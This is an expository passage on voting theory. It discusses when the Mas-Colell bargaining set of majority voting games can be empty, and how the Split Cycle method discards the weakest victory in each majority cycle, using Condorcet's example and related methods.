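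The Mas-Colell set is nonempty at this profile because it includes choosing d with no sacrifice from anyone, even though d loses to each other alternative by two votes to one. If voters 1 and 3 object with a, voters 2 and 3 can answer with c, and the other objections have similar answers.

More generally, suppose that every alternative is dominated and that an outcome gives no voter more than her second-to-last choice would. If an objection proposes some alternative y, a majority prefers some z to y. That majority can answer with z, since all its members prefer z to y and so none of them ranks z last. An efficient outcome that meets this condition is therefore always in the Mas-Colell set. With four alternatives, such an outcome always exists. Holzman and colleagues prove, with a longer argument, that the set is also nonempty with five.

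It can be empty with six alternatives. Their example adds e and f to the four-voter cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, e, f, c, d |
| 2 | d, a, e, f, b, c |
| 3 | c, d, e, f, a, b |
| 4 | b, c, f, d, e, a |

Suppose the group chooses a, possibly with sacrifices. Voters 2, 3 and 4 can object with d, and the only answer is for voters 1, 3 and 4 to propose c. Voter 1 will agree only if she is getting no more than c would give her. But c is then also an objection to the original outcome, and the only answer is for voters 1, 2 and 4 to propose b. So voter 2 must be getting no more than b would give her. Every voter would then be better off with f, so the outcome is not efficient. The other choices lead to the same contradiction. Peleg and Sudhölter (2004), in *Bargaining Sets of Voting Games*, describe this as a tension between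 efficiency and the requirement to answer every objection.

The construction extends to any larger number of alternatives and any even number of voters that is four or more. Holzman and colleagues could not find a small example with an odd number of voters. They prove that the Mas-Colell set can still be empty in that case, but their construction, which starts from Paley tournaments, uses huge numbers of voters and alternatives.

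A larger electorate usually makes an objection easier to answer because it offers more possible partners. In a simple model with randomly drawn rankings and a fixed number of alternatives, the probability that both bargaining sets are nonempty approaches one as the number of voters grows. Replacing each of n voters with at least n + 2 copies guarantees that the Mas-Colell set is nonempty, but the Aumann–Davis–Maschler set may stay empty with any number of copies.

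These guarantees often depend on voters giving up benefits, in extreme cases down to the level of their last choice. A committee that can only choose an alternative, and whose members can't make such sacrifices, may not be able to use the guarantees. The examples of empty sets hold even when sacrifices are possible.

### Discarding the weakest majority

*Split Cycle*, a voting method proposed by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, discards the victory with the smallest margin in each majority cycle, or all the victories tied for smallest. The winners are the alternatives with no remaining defeats. Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*, give a short proof that any finite set of alternatives has at least one winner. If every alternative were defeated, some of the remaining victories would form a cycle, but the method would already have discarded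 the weakest victory in that cycle.

In Condorcet's example with sixty voters, B beat C by 24 votes, C beat A by 10 and A beat B by 6. Split Cycle discards the narrowest victory, A's over B, so B wins, as Condorcet proposed. In the cycle with three voters, all the margins are equal, so the method discards all three victories and every alternative wins.

Several alternatives can win even when no margins are tied. In one example from Holliday and colleagues, d beats a by 12 votes, a beats c by 10, b beats c by 8, c beats d by 6 and d beats b by 4, with a closer result between a and b. The wins of c over d and d over b are each the weakest in a cycle of three, and the result between a and b is either the weakest in a cycle of four or does not matter. Discarding these results leaves only a and c defeated, so b and d both win.

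Several methods narrow the choice further, including Ranked Pairs, Beat Path and River, which always choose from Split Cycle's winners. Simple Stable Voting goes through the pairs of alternatives, x against y, from the largest margin to the smallest, and elects the first x that would win if y were removed. Holliday and Pacuit conjectured that it too always chooses one of Split Cycle's winners when no margins are tied. Holliday and colleagues proved this for up to six alternatives and, with a SAT solver, found a counterexample with seven.

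Split Cycle can always choose because it gives up independence. If A and B were the only candidates in Condorcet's example, A would win by 33 votes to 27. With C also running, Split Cycle disregards that majority, and B wins even though more than half of the voters prefer A to B.
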